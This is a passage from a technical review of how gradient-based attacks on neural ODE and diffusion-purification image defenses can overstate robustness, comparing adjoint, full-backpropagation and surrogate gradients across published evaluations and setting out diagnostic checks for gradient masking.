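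How odeint treats the step-size rule is less clear. According to the documentation of TorchDiffEqPack, a package from the developers of ACA and MALI, odeint keeps the step-size adjustment in the computation graph, while TorchDiffEqPack's own function removes it. This may not be true of every version of torchdiffeq. An evaluator can check by recording the accepted steps, replaying them as constants, and comparing the resulting gradient with odeint's at a loose solver tolerance.

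## What happened when evaluators replaced the adjoint

When researchers attacked neural ODE defenses by backpropagating through the solver instead of using the adjoint, measured robustness fell by 8 percentage points for SODEF, the stability-based defense, and by 35 points for an ODE that removes noise from images. Unless otherwise noted, the experiments use CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Some changed only how the gradient was computed, while others also changed the attack or compared new results with previously published ones.

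### SODEF and its reported robustness

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed SODEF so that image features start close to a stable equilibrium of the ODE. At such a point f is zero, and nearby solutions approach it. One training penalty pushes f toward zero at the starting features. Two others push the Jacobian's diagonal entries below zero and make each one larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined. If a matrix has both properties, all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, so small disturbances decay. The final linear layer has fixed weights that keep the ten class directions as far apart as possible.

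Later evaluators tested the version built on TRADES, a method of training a classifier on adversarial examples. Kang and colleagues froze a TRADES classifier, removed its last layer, and added the ODE layer with T = 5. The static TRADES classifier therefore shows how robust the model was without the ODE. They reported these accuracies under AutoAttack and its four components, where APGD is the self-tuning form of PGD:

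| Attack | TRADES alone | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted loss | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69% | 57.76% |

The other rows give reason to doubt the apparent 4-point gain in the last row. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, was the weakest of the four attacks on TRADES and the strongest on SODEF. An attack that uses the gradient should normally do better than one that doesn't. FAB hardly worked on SODEF. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient's size as well as its direction, so a gradient of the wrong size can make the estimate wrong even when every sign is correct.

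Kang and colleagues also varied the length of the solve. In this experiment they used a feature extractor without adversarial training and ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5:

| T | APGD, cross-entropy loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 73.05% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 92.67% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

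They took the rising accuracy as a benefit of longer integration. But between T = 6 and T = 8, the gradient attack went from breaking most images to breaking almost none, while Square Attack did about as well as before. At T = 8, nearly all of AutoAttack's remaining success came from Square Attack, which should also have weakened if the model had become much more robust. The pattern fits a gradient that stops being useful at around T = 7, but it doesn't show whether the gradient was wrong or merely vanishing, since contraction makes both problems grow exponentially with T.

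Two tests for gradient masking, both with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 instead of 8/255, gave opposite results. In the first, SODEF's accuracy was 55.59% under direct PGD but 34% on PGD examples made on a ResNet-18 with no ODE layer. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that masking by the ODE might be the reason. In the second, accuracy was 29.2% under direct PGD, and 43.9% and 51.3% on examples from two substitute networks, so they concluded that the ODE layer doesn't mask the gradient. But they had replaced f with a linear function, −CCᵀz, for this test. Reconstruction error doesn't affect the input gradient of a linear ODE, so the test couldn't have detected masking caused by that error.

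### Attacking SODEF through the static classifier

Croce and colleagues tested SODEF without differentiating the ODE, by constructing perturbations on the static TRADES classifier and applying them to SODEF. They say that the original evaluation had also included such a transfer, using AutoAttack's output, but that two features of AutoAttack made that transfer weak.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the classifier already gets it wrong or if no attack succeeds. The accuracies above imply that AutoAttack found a successful perturbation against TRADES for only about 32% of images (85.48 minus 53.69). The other 68% of the images given to SODEF were unmodified. These included the 54% that TRADES classified correctly under attack, and SODEF classified most of those correctly too. Transferring attacks this way can hardly lower a similar model's measured accuracy much below 54%,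 however fragile that model is.

AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbed image may be only just across the TRADES decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly.

Croce and colleagues fixed both problems by running APGD on TRADES for 100 iterations with each of three losses. They kept the highest-loss perturbation for every image, whether or not it fooled TRADES, and counted an image as broken if any of its perturbations fooled SODEF. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% with AutoAttack's default outputs and 52.2% with the APGD perturbations. The static classifier scored 53.9% under AutoAttack. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, the corresponding accuracies were 66.8%, 58.2% and 59.1%.

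The gap between 52.2% and 53.9% is 17 images, and the two figures come from different attacks, so it is weak evidence that the ODE layer reduces robustness. The results are good evidence that the layer adds none, though, because an attack tailored to SODEF could only lower SODEF's figure further. This experiment doesn't show why the gradient attacks in the original evaluation did so poorly, because it doesn't involve gradients through the solver.

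### Attacking SODEF through the solver

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) ran the standard version of AutoAttack on SODEF with backpropagation through the solver and measured a robust accuracy of 49.28%. The same table lists 57.76% with the adjoint and 53.69% for the classifier without SODEF.

Those last two figures match, to the second decimal place, the ones Kang and colleagues had published, and Lee and Kim don't mention rerunning the adjoint attack. They almost certainly compared a new experiment with an old one, so the software, solver settings or trained weights may have differed as well as the gradient. The statement that the original attack used the adjoint also comes from Lee and Kim. Kang and colleagues cite the torchdiffeq library, which offers both gradients, but don't name the one they used.

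Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap. A figure of 49.28% can't come from 512 or 1,000 images, so Lee and Kim probably used the full test set of 10,000, where sampling error is about half a point. The transferred attack in the original evaluation can't explain the gap either, because adding an attack can only lower the measured accuracy.

The comparison with the static classifier is more reliable because Croce and colleagues independently obtained nearly the same baseline. Adding the ODE layer reduced robust accuracy from 53.69% to 49.28%. The direct attack also did better than the transferred one, which suggests that some adversarial examples exploit the ODE layer itself. Together with the weak gradient attacks in the original table, this makes a faulty gradient the most likely reason for the inflated figure, but no one tested this by changing only the gradient.

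### The probability flow ODE

Lee and Kim ran a cleaner comparison on a different kind of neural ODE, which comes from diffusion models. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. As a defense, it acts as a filter in front of an ordinary classifier: it adds enough noise to an image to drown out an adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise in small steps. The best-known defense of this kind, DiffPure, removes the noise by solving a stochastic differential equation,

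dx = [μ(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw,

from t = 0.1 back to t = 0. Here μ and g describe how noise enters, w is a source of fresh randomness, and s is a neural network that estimates the direction in which noisy images become more probable. The probability flow ODE produces the same distribution of images at each time without the fresh randomness:

dx/dt = μ(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t).

Since s is a neural network, this is a neural ODE whose state is the image. Only the noise at the start is random, so an attacker averages the gradient over several draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

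Lee and Kim solved the ODE with steps of 0.01, so removing the noise took ten steps. They attacked it with 200 iterations of PGD, 20 noise samples per iteration and 512 test images:

| Attack gradient | Step size in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 0.010 | 70.47% ± 0.99 |
| Full backpropagation | 0.010 | 35.96% ± 0.89 |
| Surrogate | 0.025 | 36.41% ± 1.30 |

The first two rows have the same defense, attack and step size, but changing the gradient halved the measured accuracy, a difference of about 177 images out of 512.

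The surrogate gradient in the third row belongs to a different program, which removes the same noise in four steps instead of ten. It isn't the gradient of the deployed solver, yet it worked as well as the exact one to within the variation between runs. This makes it hard to blame the adjoint's failure on ordinary discretization mismatch. For a first-order solver with step h, the discrete gradient differs from that of the ideal ODE by roughly c·h, and the adjoint gradient by c′·h. The surrogate's error as an attack gradient is then about

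c · (0.025 − 0.010) = 0.015c,

while the adjoint's is about 0.010(c′ − c). In the one-dimensional example used earlier to derive the two gradients, c′ − c had about the same size as c. If that holds here, the adjoint should have been slightly more accurate than the surrogate, and the attack should have succeeded.

Something else must therefore have gone wrong, or the mismatch must be much larger than usual. One possible cause is reconstruction error. Removing noise contracts the directions that contain only noise, so a backward solve expands them and amplifies the considerable error from taking ten coarse steps.

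A second possible explanation is that the ODE becomes very stiff at the end of the solve. In a direction where natural images don't vary, all variation is noise, and near t = 0 its standard deviation is roughly proportional to √t. The ODE must therefore shrink the noise at a rate of about 1/(2t). If the forward solver uses Euler's method and last evaluates the network at t = 0.01, the rate there is 50, and the step multiplies a disturbance by 1 − 0.01 · 50 = 0.5. An adjoint solver starts from the other end. If it first evaluates the network at t = 0.0001, the rate is 5,000 and the factor is 1 − 0.01 · 5,000 = −49. After this single step, the adjoint vector has the wrong sign in that direction and is about 100 times too large. The error still comes from the index shift between the two gradients, but here the Jacobian changes too fast for the usual estimate to apply. The surrogate avoids this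 error because backpropagation uses only the times at which the forward solver evaluated the network.

A programming error is also possible. Lee and Kim attribute the failure to the adjoint's dependence on its numerical solver, but they ran no experiment to separate these causes. Their result shows that the adjoint, as they used it, failed badly on a real image defense, but a more careful adjoint might have worked.

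### DiffPure and coarser surrogates

DiffPure keeps the fresh randomness and uses steps of 0.001, so it evaluates the network 100 times. Its original evaluation used the adjoint to attack it because storing every step would have taken too much memory. This adjoint is the stochastic counterpart of the ODE method. Such adjoints can be biased, but this one isn't, because the size of DiffPure's noise, g(t), doesn't depend on the image.

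Lee and Kim could store at most 20 denoising steps on a 40 GB GPU, so they attacked DiffPure with surrogates:

| Attack gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% ± 1.03 |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% ± 1.44 |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% ± 1.18 |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% ± 1.02 |

Every surrogate, even the four-step one, outperformed the adjoint. But unlike the probability flow ODE, DiffPure became harder to break as the surrogate got coarser. A four-step surrogate approximates ten deterministic steps much better than it approximates 100 random ones. An evaluator therefore shouldn't trust a coarse surrogate elsewhere without trying finer ones, even though a coarse one worked well on the ODE.

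In this comparison the number of steps changed along with the gradient method, so the 27.5-point gap can't be attributed to the adjoint alone. The gap also depends on the attack. With AutoAttack, the DiffPure paper had reported 70.64% accuracy using the adjoint, and Lee and Kim measured 63.60% using the surrogate, so the better gradient lowered accuracy by only 7 points. PGD was weaker than AutoAttack when both used the adjoint, but much stronger when both used the surrogate.

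When the attacks stop may explain part of this, because a better gradient is of limited use to an attack that stops too early. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that a random defense can misclassify an image once by chance, so an attack that stops at the first misclassification may leave a perturbation that usually fails. They therefore keep optimizing every image, including those already misclassified.

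### Surrogate gradients in practice

Surrogates have also shown that robustness was overestimated for defenses that never used an adjoint. The original evaluation of GDMP, another diffusion-based defense, used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forward but replaces part of it with a simpler function in the backward pass. GDMP purifies each image four times, using 36 denoising steps each time. Lee and Kim used a surrogate with four rounds of six steps, and accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

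They also tested surrogates that used a different sampling method from the defense. DDPM adds fresh noise at every denoising step, while DDIM is deterministic. With 100 noising steps, a defense using DDPM had an accuracy of 44.77% under a DDPM attack and 46.68% under a DDIM attack. A defense using DDIM had an accuracy of 37.15% under a DDIM attack and 40.51% under a DDPM attack. With 200 noising steps, the mismatch again raised the defense's accuracy by about two points. Gradients from the wrong sampler were therefore much more useful to the attacker than the adjoint gradients in the same researchers' other experiments.

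A surrogate that more closely resembles the defense can produce a weaker attack. With 200 noising steps, giving the attack more denoising steps sometimes made it less successful. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates against their own defense, which purifies each image eight times. The best used three rounds with one, one and five denoising steps, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 55.82%. One with four rounds of five steps reduced it to 56.80%, a difference small enough to be noise. Surrogates that skipped the early, low-noise rounds left accuracy at 60% to 63%. Shorter surrogates have less randomness to average out, which may compensate for being less faithful. Lee and Kim reported the lowest accuracy among the six, which is the safe choice when no one can predict which surrogate will work best.

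In the same experiments, DiffPure lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers, although earlier adjoint-based results had suggested that it makes them more robust. Lee and Kim purified images with five denoising steps and used the same five steps in the attack. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% alone, 58.24% with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. A TRADES classifier fell from 55.32% to 54.02% and 51.52%. SODEF likewise seemed to help under the adjoint but did not help under a better gradient.

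### Exact gradients through all 100 steps

Checkpointing makes the full DiffPure gradient affordable, so a surrogate is no longer necessary. Kang, Song and Li saved a checkpoint at every step. Their results can be set beside the earlier ones for two classifiers of different sizes:

| Attack on DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint with AutoAttack | 70.64% | 71.29% |
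| 20-step surrogate with PGD | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack, full gradient | 46.88% | 45.31% |

Besides using a different gradient from the adjoint attack, DiffAttack adds a loss at intermediate times that pushes each partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same diffusion time, partly to counter vanishing gradients. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the drop from 70.64% to 46.88% came from the exact gradient. DiffAttack's results on this defense are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test on 64 images or a small multiple of that. With 64 images, sampling error is about 6 points, roughly the size of DiffAttack's advantage over the surrogate on the larger classifier.

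Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, kept the ordinary PGD attack and focused on running it for long enough. They argued that the surrogate attack didn't use the full gradient, and that a previous attack that did, also through checkpointing, used too few iterations or noise samples and left DiffPure at 53.52%. Using 200 iterations and 20 noise samples, which took 400,000 evaluations of the denoising network per image, they measured 45.83% on 512 images. Doubling the noise samples gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%, so the attack had stopped improving.

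Li and colleagues present their result as an improvement on the 51.13% from Lee and Kim. That figure is for the larger classifier, and Lee and Kim's 20-step surrogate had already reached 46.84% on the smaller one. The exact gradient through all 100 steps improved on the surrogate by 1 to 5 points, depending on which figure is the right baseline. Most of the correction to DiffPure's reported robustness therefore came from abandoning the adjoint rather than from making its replacement exact.

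The attacks that produced 53.52% and 45.83% both used full gradients from checkpointing, so a correct gradient alone didn't guarantee a strong attack.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of denoising steps. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps, 41.02% with ten and 41.41% with one. Because DDIM solves the probability flow ODE, these results provide independent evidence on the cleanest comparison above. Exact gradients gave robust accuracy of 36% in one group's experiments and 41% to 42% in the other's, with different settings, while the adjoint gave 70%. A one-step solve is as robust as a 100-step solve, so a longer computation makes the gradient harder to compute but doesn't protect the classifier.

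### One adjoint call or many

Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, kept the adjoint but changed how the attack called it. DiffPure's original code runs the whole denoising process in one solver call, and the attack then computes the gradient in one adjoint call. Yeh and colleagues split the process into 100 solver calls, one per step, each with its own adjoint call. With this change, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack with 20 noise samples fell from 76.56% to 64.06% on CIFAR-10, from 26.56% to 20.31% on CIFAR-100, and from 46.88% to 28.13% on ImageNet.

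They attribute the improvement to a finer approximation of the gradient. A more specific explanation is that each call saves its end state as a checkpoint, so reconstruction errors accumulate over only one step instead of 100. The improvement is the best available evidence that reconstruction error was part of the problem in DiffPure, because the attack, the defense and the use of an adjoint all stayed the same.

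The new figure of 64.06% is also close to the 63.60% that Lee and Kim measured using AutoAttack with a surrogate. This would be consistent with the adjoint having lost most of its disadvantage. But the CIFAR-10 test used only 64 images, so the drop from 76.56% to 64.06% is a difference of eight images, and the two experiments could agree by chance.

### Newer defenses

An incomplete gradient can still inflate measured robustness, as it did for the defense that Yeh and colleagues propose. The defense sends each image through two interacting diffusion processes, partly to make attacks require more computation. Its accuracy was 93.75% under DiffAttack but 53.12% under PGD with EOT, while DiffPure scored 46.88% under both. Yeh and colleagues explain that the defense scored higher under DiffAttack because that attack computes the gradient through only one of the two processes. They acknowledge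 that their other results may also overestimate robustness because the attacks approximate the gradient.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the amount of noise for each image according to a neural network's estimate of how far the image is from clean data. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than with a fixed amount. Because the noise level depends on the input, the exact gradient includes each pixel's effect on that level. An attack that treats the level as constant omits this term, just as an attack on an adaptive solver omits the input's effect on the step sizes.

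## Finding out why an attack on a neural ODE fails

A gradient attack on a neural ODE can fail because the gradient is wrong, because the loss is too flat to follow, because the attack stopped too early, or because the model is robust. An evaluator can't identify the cause from robust accuracy alone, but can narrow it down with a series of tests, starting with a check of the gradient.

### Checking the gradient against the forward pass

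The most direct test needs only forward passes. Move the image a small distance η both ways along a direction v, run the deployed solver each time, and compute

D = [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η.

If g is the gradient of the deployed program, D should be close to gᵀv. *GradRepair-ODE* (Bi and Chia, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison while training neural ODEs, and gives the error of D as O(η²) + O(u/η), where u is the size of the rounding error. A disagreement between D and gᵀv is therefore evidence that g is not the program's gradient only if η is small enough to limit the first term and large enough to limit the second.

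The earlier example with dz/dt = −z², z(0) = 1.2 and two Euler steps shows the check at work. Let the loss be the final state. The discrete gradient was −0.104 and the adjoint with stored states gave 0.330. With η = 0.01, the solver returns 0.363732 from 1.21 and 0.365812 from 1.19, so

D = (0.363732 − 0.365812) / 0.02 = −0.104.

The discrete gradient passes and the adjoint fails, with the wrong sign. Other values of η give the following, if each output may be off by one unit in its last binary digit:

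| η | D without rounding | Possible error, 32-bit | Possible error, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | −0.10500 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻² | −0.10401 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | −0.10400 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | −0.10400 | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest η could give a derivative estimate of either sign. Contracting models need 64-bit arithmetic even at a sensible η. If the derivative is 2 × 10⁻⁷, as in the example that lost its forward path, moving the input by 0.01 each way changes the output by only 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the spacing of 32-bit numbers near 1. But a 64-bit run differs slightly from the 32-bit classifier, so it is best to check the gradient code entirely in 64-bit first, then compare the 32-bit gradient with the 64-bit one.

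Adaptive solvers add jumps to the output as the input varies. In the earlier example, where the solver rejects a step once z(0) exceeds 1, the output has a slope of about 0.6 on either side of the jump, but a finite difference taken across it gives 7.8 with η = 0.001 and 73 with η = 0.0001. An estimate that grows as η shrinks indicates a jump, and recording the accepted and rejected steps of both runs confirms it. Replaying one recorded list of steps in both runs removes the jump, but the test then checks only the gradient that treats step sizes as constant. If that gradient passes on the replay but fails on the full solver away from any jump, it probably fails because it omits the derivatives of the step sizes.

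The choice of direction also matters, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the slope along a random unit vector is typically only about 1/55 of the gradient's length. For an ℓ∞ attack, the gradient's sign vector is a more useful direction, since PGD moves along it. The true gradient's sign vector gives the steepest slope of all sign vectors, so an evaluator can measure D along the sign vectors of the adjoint and discrete gradients and see which raises the loss faster.

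Passing a gradient check shows only that the gradient is accurate for one image, at one point and in the directions tried. The check should be repeated at points the attack reaches, because a gradient that is accurate at the clean image may become less accurate as the attack proceeds. Passing also doesn't show that the gradient is useful beyond a very small neighborhood of the point checked.

### Comparing the adjoint with the discrete gradient

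Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients in a single number, with 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. It can be misleading for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 image has one component of 200 and 3,071 components of 1, and the adjoint gets the large one right but reverses all the others. The cosine similarity is

(200² − 3,071) / (200² + 3,071) = 0.86.

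A PGD step that follows the signs of the adjoint gradient changes the loss in proportion to 200 − 3,071 = −2,871, so it lowers the loss almost as fast as a correct step would raise it.

Counting the components whose signs agree has the opposite weakness, because it gives tiny components as much weight as large ones. Weighting each component by its size in the discrete gradient solves both problems. If components with the wrong sign make up a share w of the total size, a small sign-based step has 1 − 2w times the first-order effect it would have if every sign were correct.

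Neither measure shows which gradient is right, and the two gradients can agree when both are wrong. Bi and Chia computed gradients for six small systems with a coarse solver and again with finer steps. On Robertson's stiff chemical problem and on a bouncing ball, both gradients pointed in the opposite direction to a much more accurate reference (cosine similarity −1.000). When they removed finite differences from their acceptance rule, the rule accepted 18 unsafe updates. They studied training, where an accurate solution is a reasonable standard. For an attack on a coarse solver, an accurate reference can be the wrong target, so the gradients have to be checked against finite differences on the deployed solver.

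### Finding the fault in the backward solve

If the discrete gradient passes and the backsolve adjoint fails, the evaluator next stores the forward states and compares them with the states recomputed in the backward solve, at the same times along the whole path. A large gap proves that reconstruction failed, but not that it caused the bad gradient, since a linear ODE can have wrong states and a correct input gradient. Even a small gap can be harmful, as on Robertson's problem, where an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in one concentration was enough to stop the solver.

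Running the adjoint with stored states helps to separate the causes of a gradient mismatch. If its gradient matches the discrete gradient but the backsolve adjoint's does not, the error comes from reconstructing the states. If neither adjoint matches the discrete gradient, the error comes from discretizing the adjoint equation, and possibly from reconstruction as well.

Tightening the tolerance of the backward solve alone shows how much of the error comes from the backward solver's steps. When the forward solve is accurate and the dynamics don't contract too strongly, the adjoint gradient should approach the discrete gradient. With a coarse forward solver, it may move away from the discrete gradient. In the two-step Euler example, the backsolve adjoint gave 0.361, but an exact backward solve from the same end state, 0.3648, gives (1 − 0.3648)² = 0.403, which is further from the correct −0.104.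 A gradient that settles as the backward tolerance tightens has converged, but perhaps to the derivative of the wrong computation. Tightening the forward tolerance as well would bring the adjoint and discrete gradients together, but it would also change the model under attack.

### Changing the loss

An attack can fail even when the backward pass is correct, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits can vanish. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's softmax probability. If the correct logit leads by a margin m, this probability is at most about e⁻ᵐ. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 once m passes about 17, and the derivative for its logit becomes zero. The gradient then includes only the terms that raise the wrong logits, not the term that lowers the correct one. At a margin of roughly 90 to 100,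 the wrong classes' probabilities also become zero, and so does the whole gradient.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this in networks that read the marks on ballots, with no ODE and no defense. One image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6 had a gradient of exactly zero, while a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a nonzero gradient. Under a self-tuning PGD attack with cross-entropy, one residual network had an accuracy of 16.8% for perturbations of 4/255 and 64.4% when every pixel could take any value. With a loss based on the difference between the logits, its accuracy was 0% at every perturbation size tested.

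Saturation and contraction both shrink the gradient in a neural ODE, and their effects multiply. With a margin of m, the gradient starts at about e⁻ᵐ, and a contracting ODE multiplies it by e^(−λT). A margin of 50 or a contraction of e⁻⁵⁰ is harmless alone in 32-bit arithmetic, but together they give e⁻¹⁰⁰, which may round to zero. Scaling up the loss helps when contraction is the only problem, but it can't restore a softmax probability that is already zero.

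Repeating PGD with the CW margin loss, and changing nothing else, tests whether cross-entropy caused the failure. The derivative of the margin loss is always 1 for the highest wrong logit and −1 for the correct one. If the attack now succeeds, the gradient through the solver was good enough and cross-entropy was the obstacle. If it still fails, saturation may have been only one of several problems. Recording the logit margins and the share of images with an exactly zero gradient takes almost no extra effort and makes the result easier to interpret.

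### Warning signs in the attack results

The remaining tests look at the outcome of attacks. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, while cautioning that they may not cover every case:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation leaves some images correctly classified.
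- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Running more iterations shows whether an attack stopped too early. If accuracy is still falling at the last iteration, the reported accuracy is too high. A plateau is harder to interpret because a wrong gradient can also cause one. In the Euler example, the adjoint attack moves to 1.3 and stays there however long it runs. Restarts from random points help if the attack is stuck at a bad starting point, but they do not guarantee that it avoids saturation, since *Busting the Paper Ballot* notes that a zero gradient can also occur after the first step.

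With an unbounded perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. An attack that passes this test may still fail with small perturbations, because it then needs a much better gradient.

Results at just a few bounded perturbation sizes can raise suspicion that an attack is failing. In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 model with an end time of 500. Its accuracy under PGD was 25.07% for perturbations of 8/255 and 20.24% for 20/255, even though the attack also used more iterations for the larger perturbations. They attribute this to real robustness from the long solve. They argue that the solver can't be masking the gradient, because models with an end time of 1 were no more robust than residual networks. But a gradient can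 deteriorate as the solve gets longer, so the result at an end time of 1 doesn't rule out masking at 500. They also tested only PGD and a variant with momentum, both of which depend on the gradient. The nearly flat accuracies are at least as strong evidence of a problem with the attack as they are of robustness.

If a modest gradient-free attack beats a long PGD run, the problem is with PGD. If the gradient-free attack fails, that may only mean that searching thousands of pixel values without a gradient is difficult.

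Transfer attacks also give one-sided evidence. Zakwan and colleagues made adversarial examples on a plain neural ODE and tried them on their contractive version. On MNIST with perturbations of 0.03, accuracy was 64.9% under direct PGD and 89.3% under the transferred examples. They concluded that contraction doesn't mask the gradient. The result shows that the direct gradient was useful, but not that it was accurate. Examples from a different model may transfer poorly for other reasons, and a better gradient might have lowered accuracy below 64.9%.

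### A worked diagnosis: stabilized neural ODEs

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020, published in conference proceedings in 2022), Huang, Yu and colleagues applied several of these tests to their own defense. Their ODE block has two sets of variables, coupled through a weight matrix and its negative transpose. Without the activation function and damping, such a block preserves the length of the state. SONet consists entirely of these blocks, while SOBlock replaces the first layer of a residual network with one. The team trained both networks on clean CIFAR-10 images only.

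PGD used cross-entropy, started at the clean image and moved up to 0.031 per pixel. The solver comparison used SOBlock in a wide residual network, and an ordinary neural ODE called ODENet. The tolerance applies only to adaptive solvers:

| Model and solver | Tolerance | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock, Euler or fourth-order Runge-Kutta | none | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock, Dormand-Prince | 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% |
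| SOBlock, Dormand-Prince | 0.01 | 64.66% | 46.40% |
| SOBlock, Dormand-Prince | 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| SOBlock, Bogacki-Shampine | 0.1 | 66.00% | 52.84% |
| SOBlock, Bogacki-Shampine | 0.01 | 67.06% | 59.74% |
| SOBlock, Bogacki-Shampine | 0.001 | 65.03% | 55.31% |
| SOBlock, adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 61.16% | 55.84% |
| SOBlock, adaptive Heun | 0.01 | 63.95% | 53.79% |
| SOBlock, adaptive Heun | 0.001 | 57.68% | 45.33% |
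| ODENet, Euler or fourth-order Runge-Kutta | none | 0% | 0% |
| ODENet, Dormand-Prince | 0.1 | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| ODENet, Dormand-Prince | 0.01 | 37.20% | 8.36% |
| ODENet, Dormand-Prince | 0.001 | 36.19% | 7.75% |

They then attacked smaller models, based on a ten-layer residual network, with CW and with SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the model's outputs along random directions. The ODE models used Dormand-Prince with a tolerance of 0.1. The last row is a conventional network trained with TRADES:

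| Model | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet, 32 channels | 53.67% | 19.62% | 0% | 2.50% |
| SOBlock, 32 channels | 58.21% | 52.01% | 0% | 7.64% |
| SONet, 64 channels | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock, 64 channels | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| TRADES, 64 channels | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SPSA, run for only 20 iterations with 32 samples each, beat 1,000 steps of PGD on every ODE model. On the TRADES network it was much weaker than PGD, as a gradient-free attack normally is. These results are strong evidence that PGD failed on the ODE models and that those models were not robust. They also count against *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), which argues that adaptive solvers make a model more robust by limiting the error an adversarial perturbation can cause.

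### Testing the step-size explanation

Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive step sizes mask the gradient. As evidence they recorded where ODENet's steps ended, on a solve from 0 to 1, after different numbers of PGD iterations:

| Tolerance | 1 iteration | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.244 |
| 0.01 | 0.155, 0.827 | 0.150, 0.793 | 0.149, 0.789 |
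| 0.001 | 0.097, 0.423 | 0.096, 0.420 | 0.094, 0.409, 0.981 |

Huang and colleagues say in their conference slides that these shifts confound the gradients for PGD, and that the effect weakens at tighter tolerances. The end of the first step fits this, moving by 0.018, 0.006 and 0.003 as the tolerance tightens. The end of the second step doesn't fit, because it moves by 0.038 at a tolerance of 0.01, the largest shift in the table, and the solver adds a step at 0.001.

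Each PGD update differentiates the steps the solver takes in that update, so a drift over 1,000 iterations doesn't make any single gradient wrong. A gradient could still be wrong if it omits the image's effect on the step sizes within one update. No one measured this effect in these models, but it could be considerable at a tolerance of 0.1.

If masking were the main cause, accuracy should approach the fixed-step result of 0% as the tolerance tightens. For SOBlock with Dormand-Prince, accuracy falls from 63.20% to 46.40%, but making the tolerance another ten times smaller only lowers it to 46.20%. With the two lower-order solvers, some of the trends aren't monotonic. Huang and colleagues suggest that loose tolerances also harm training, which is possible. If they do, the tolerance results are harder to use as evidence for masking.

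The CW result is a more serious problem. CW also takes its gradients through the adaptive solver, and it reduced three of the four ODE models to 0% accuracy, so those gradients were useful. Huang and colleagues say CW has "robust gradients" because of its hinge loss. A different loss can avoid saturation, but it can't repair a faulty backward pass through the solver. SPSA also used a logit margin, so it differed from PGD in both its loss and its gradient, and avoiding saturation could explain its success equally well.

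Gradients of exactly zero can explain only some of the attack's failures. PGD started at the clean image, so it could never change an image whose gradient was zero there, whether it ran for 20 steps or 1,000. Such images could make up most of those that SOBlock still classified correctly, since its accuracy barely changed with more steps. But the 64-channel SONet's accuracy fell from 61.62% to 24.25%, so more than a third of the images had usable gradients and needed a longer attack. Milder saturation, slow progress or gradient error may have delayed the attack on those images.

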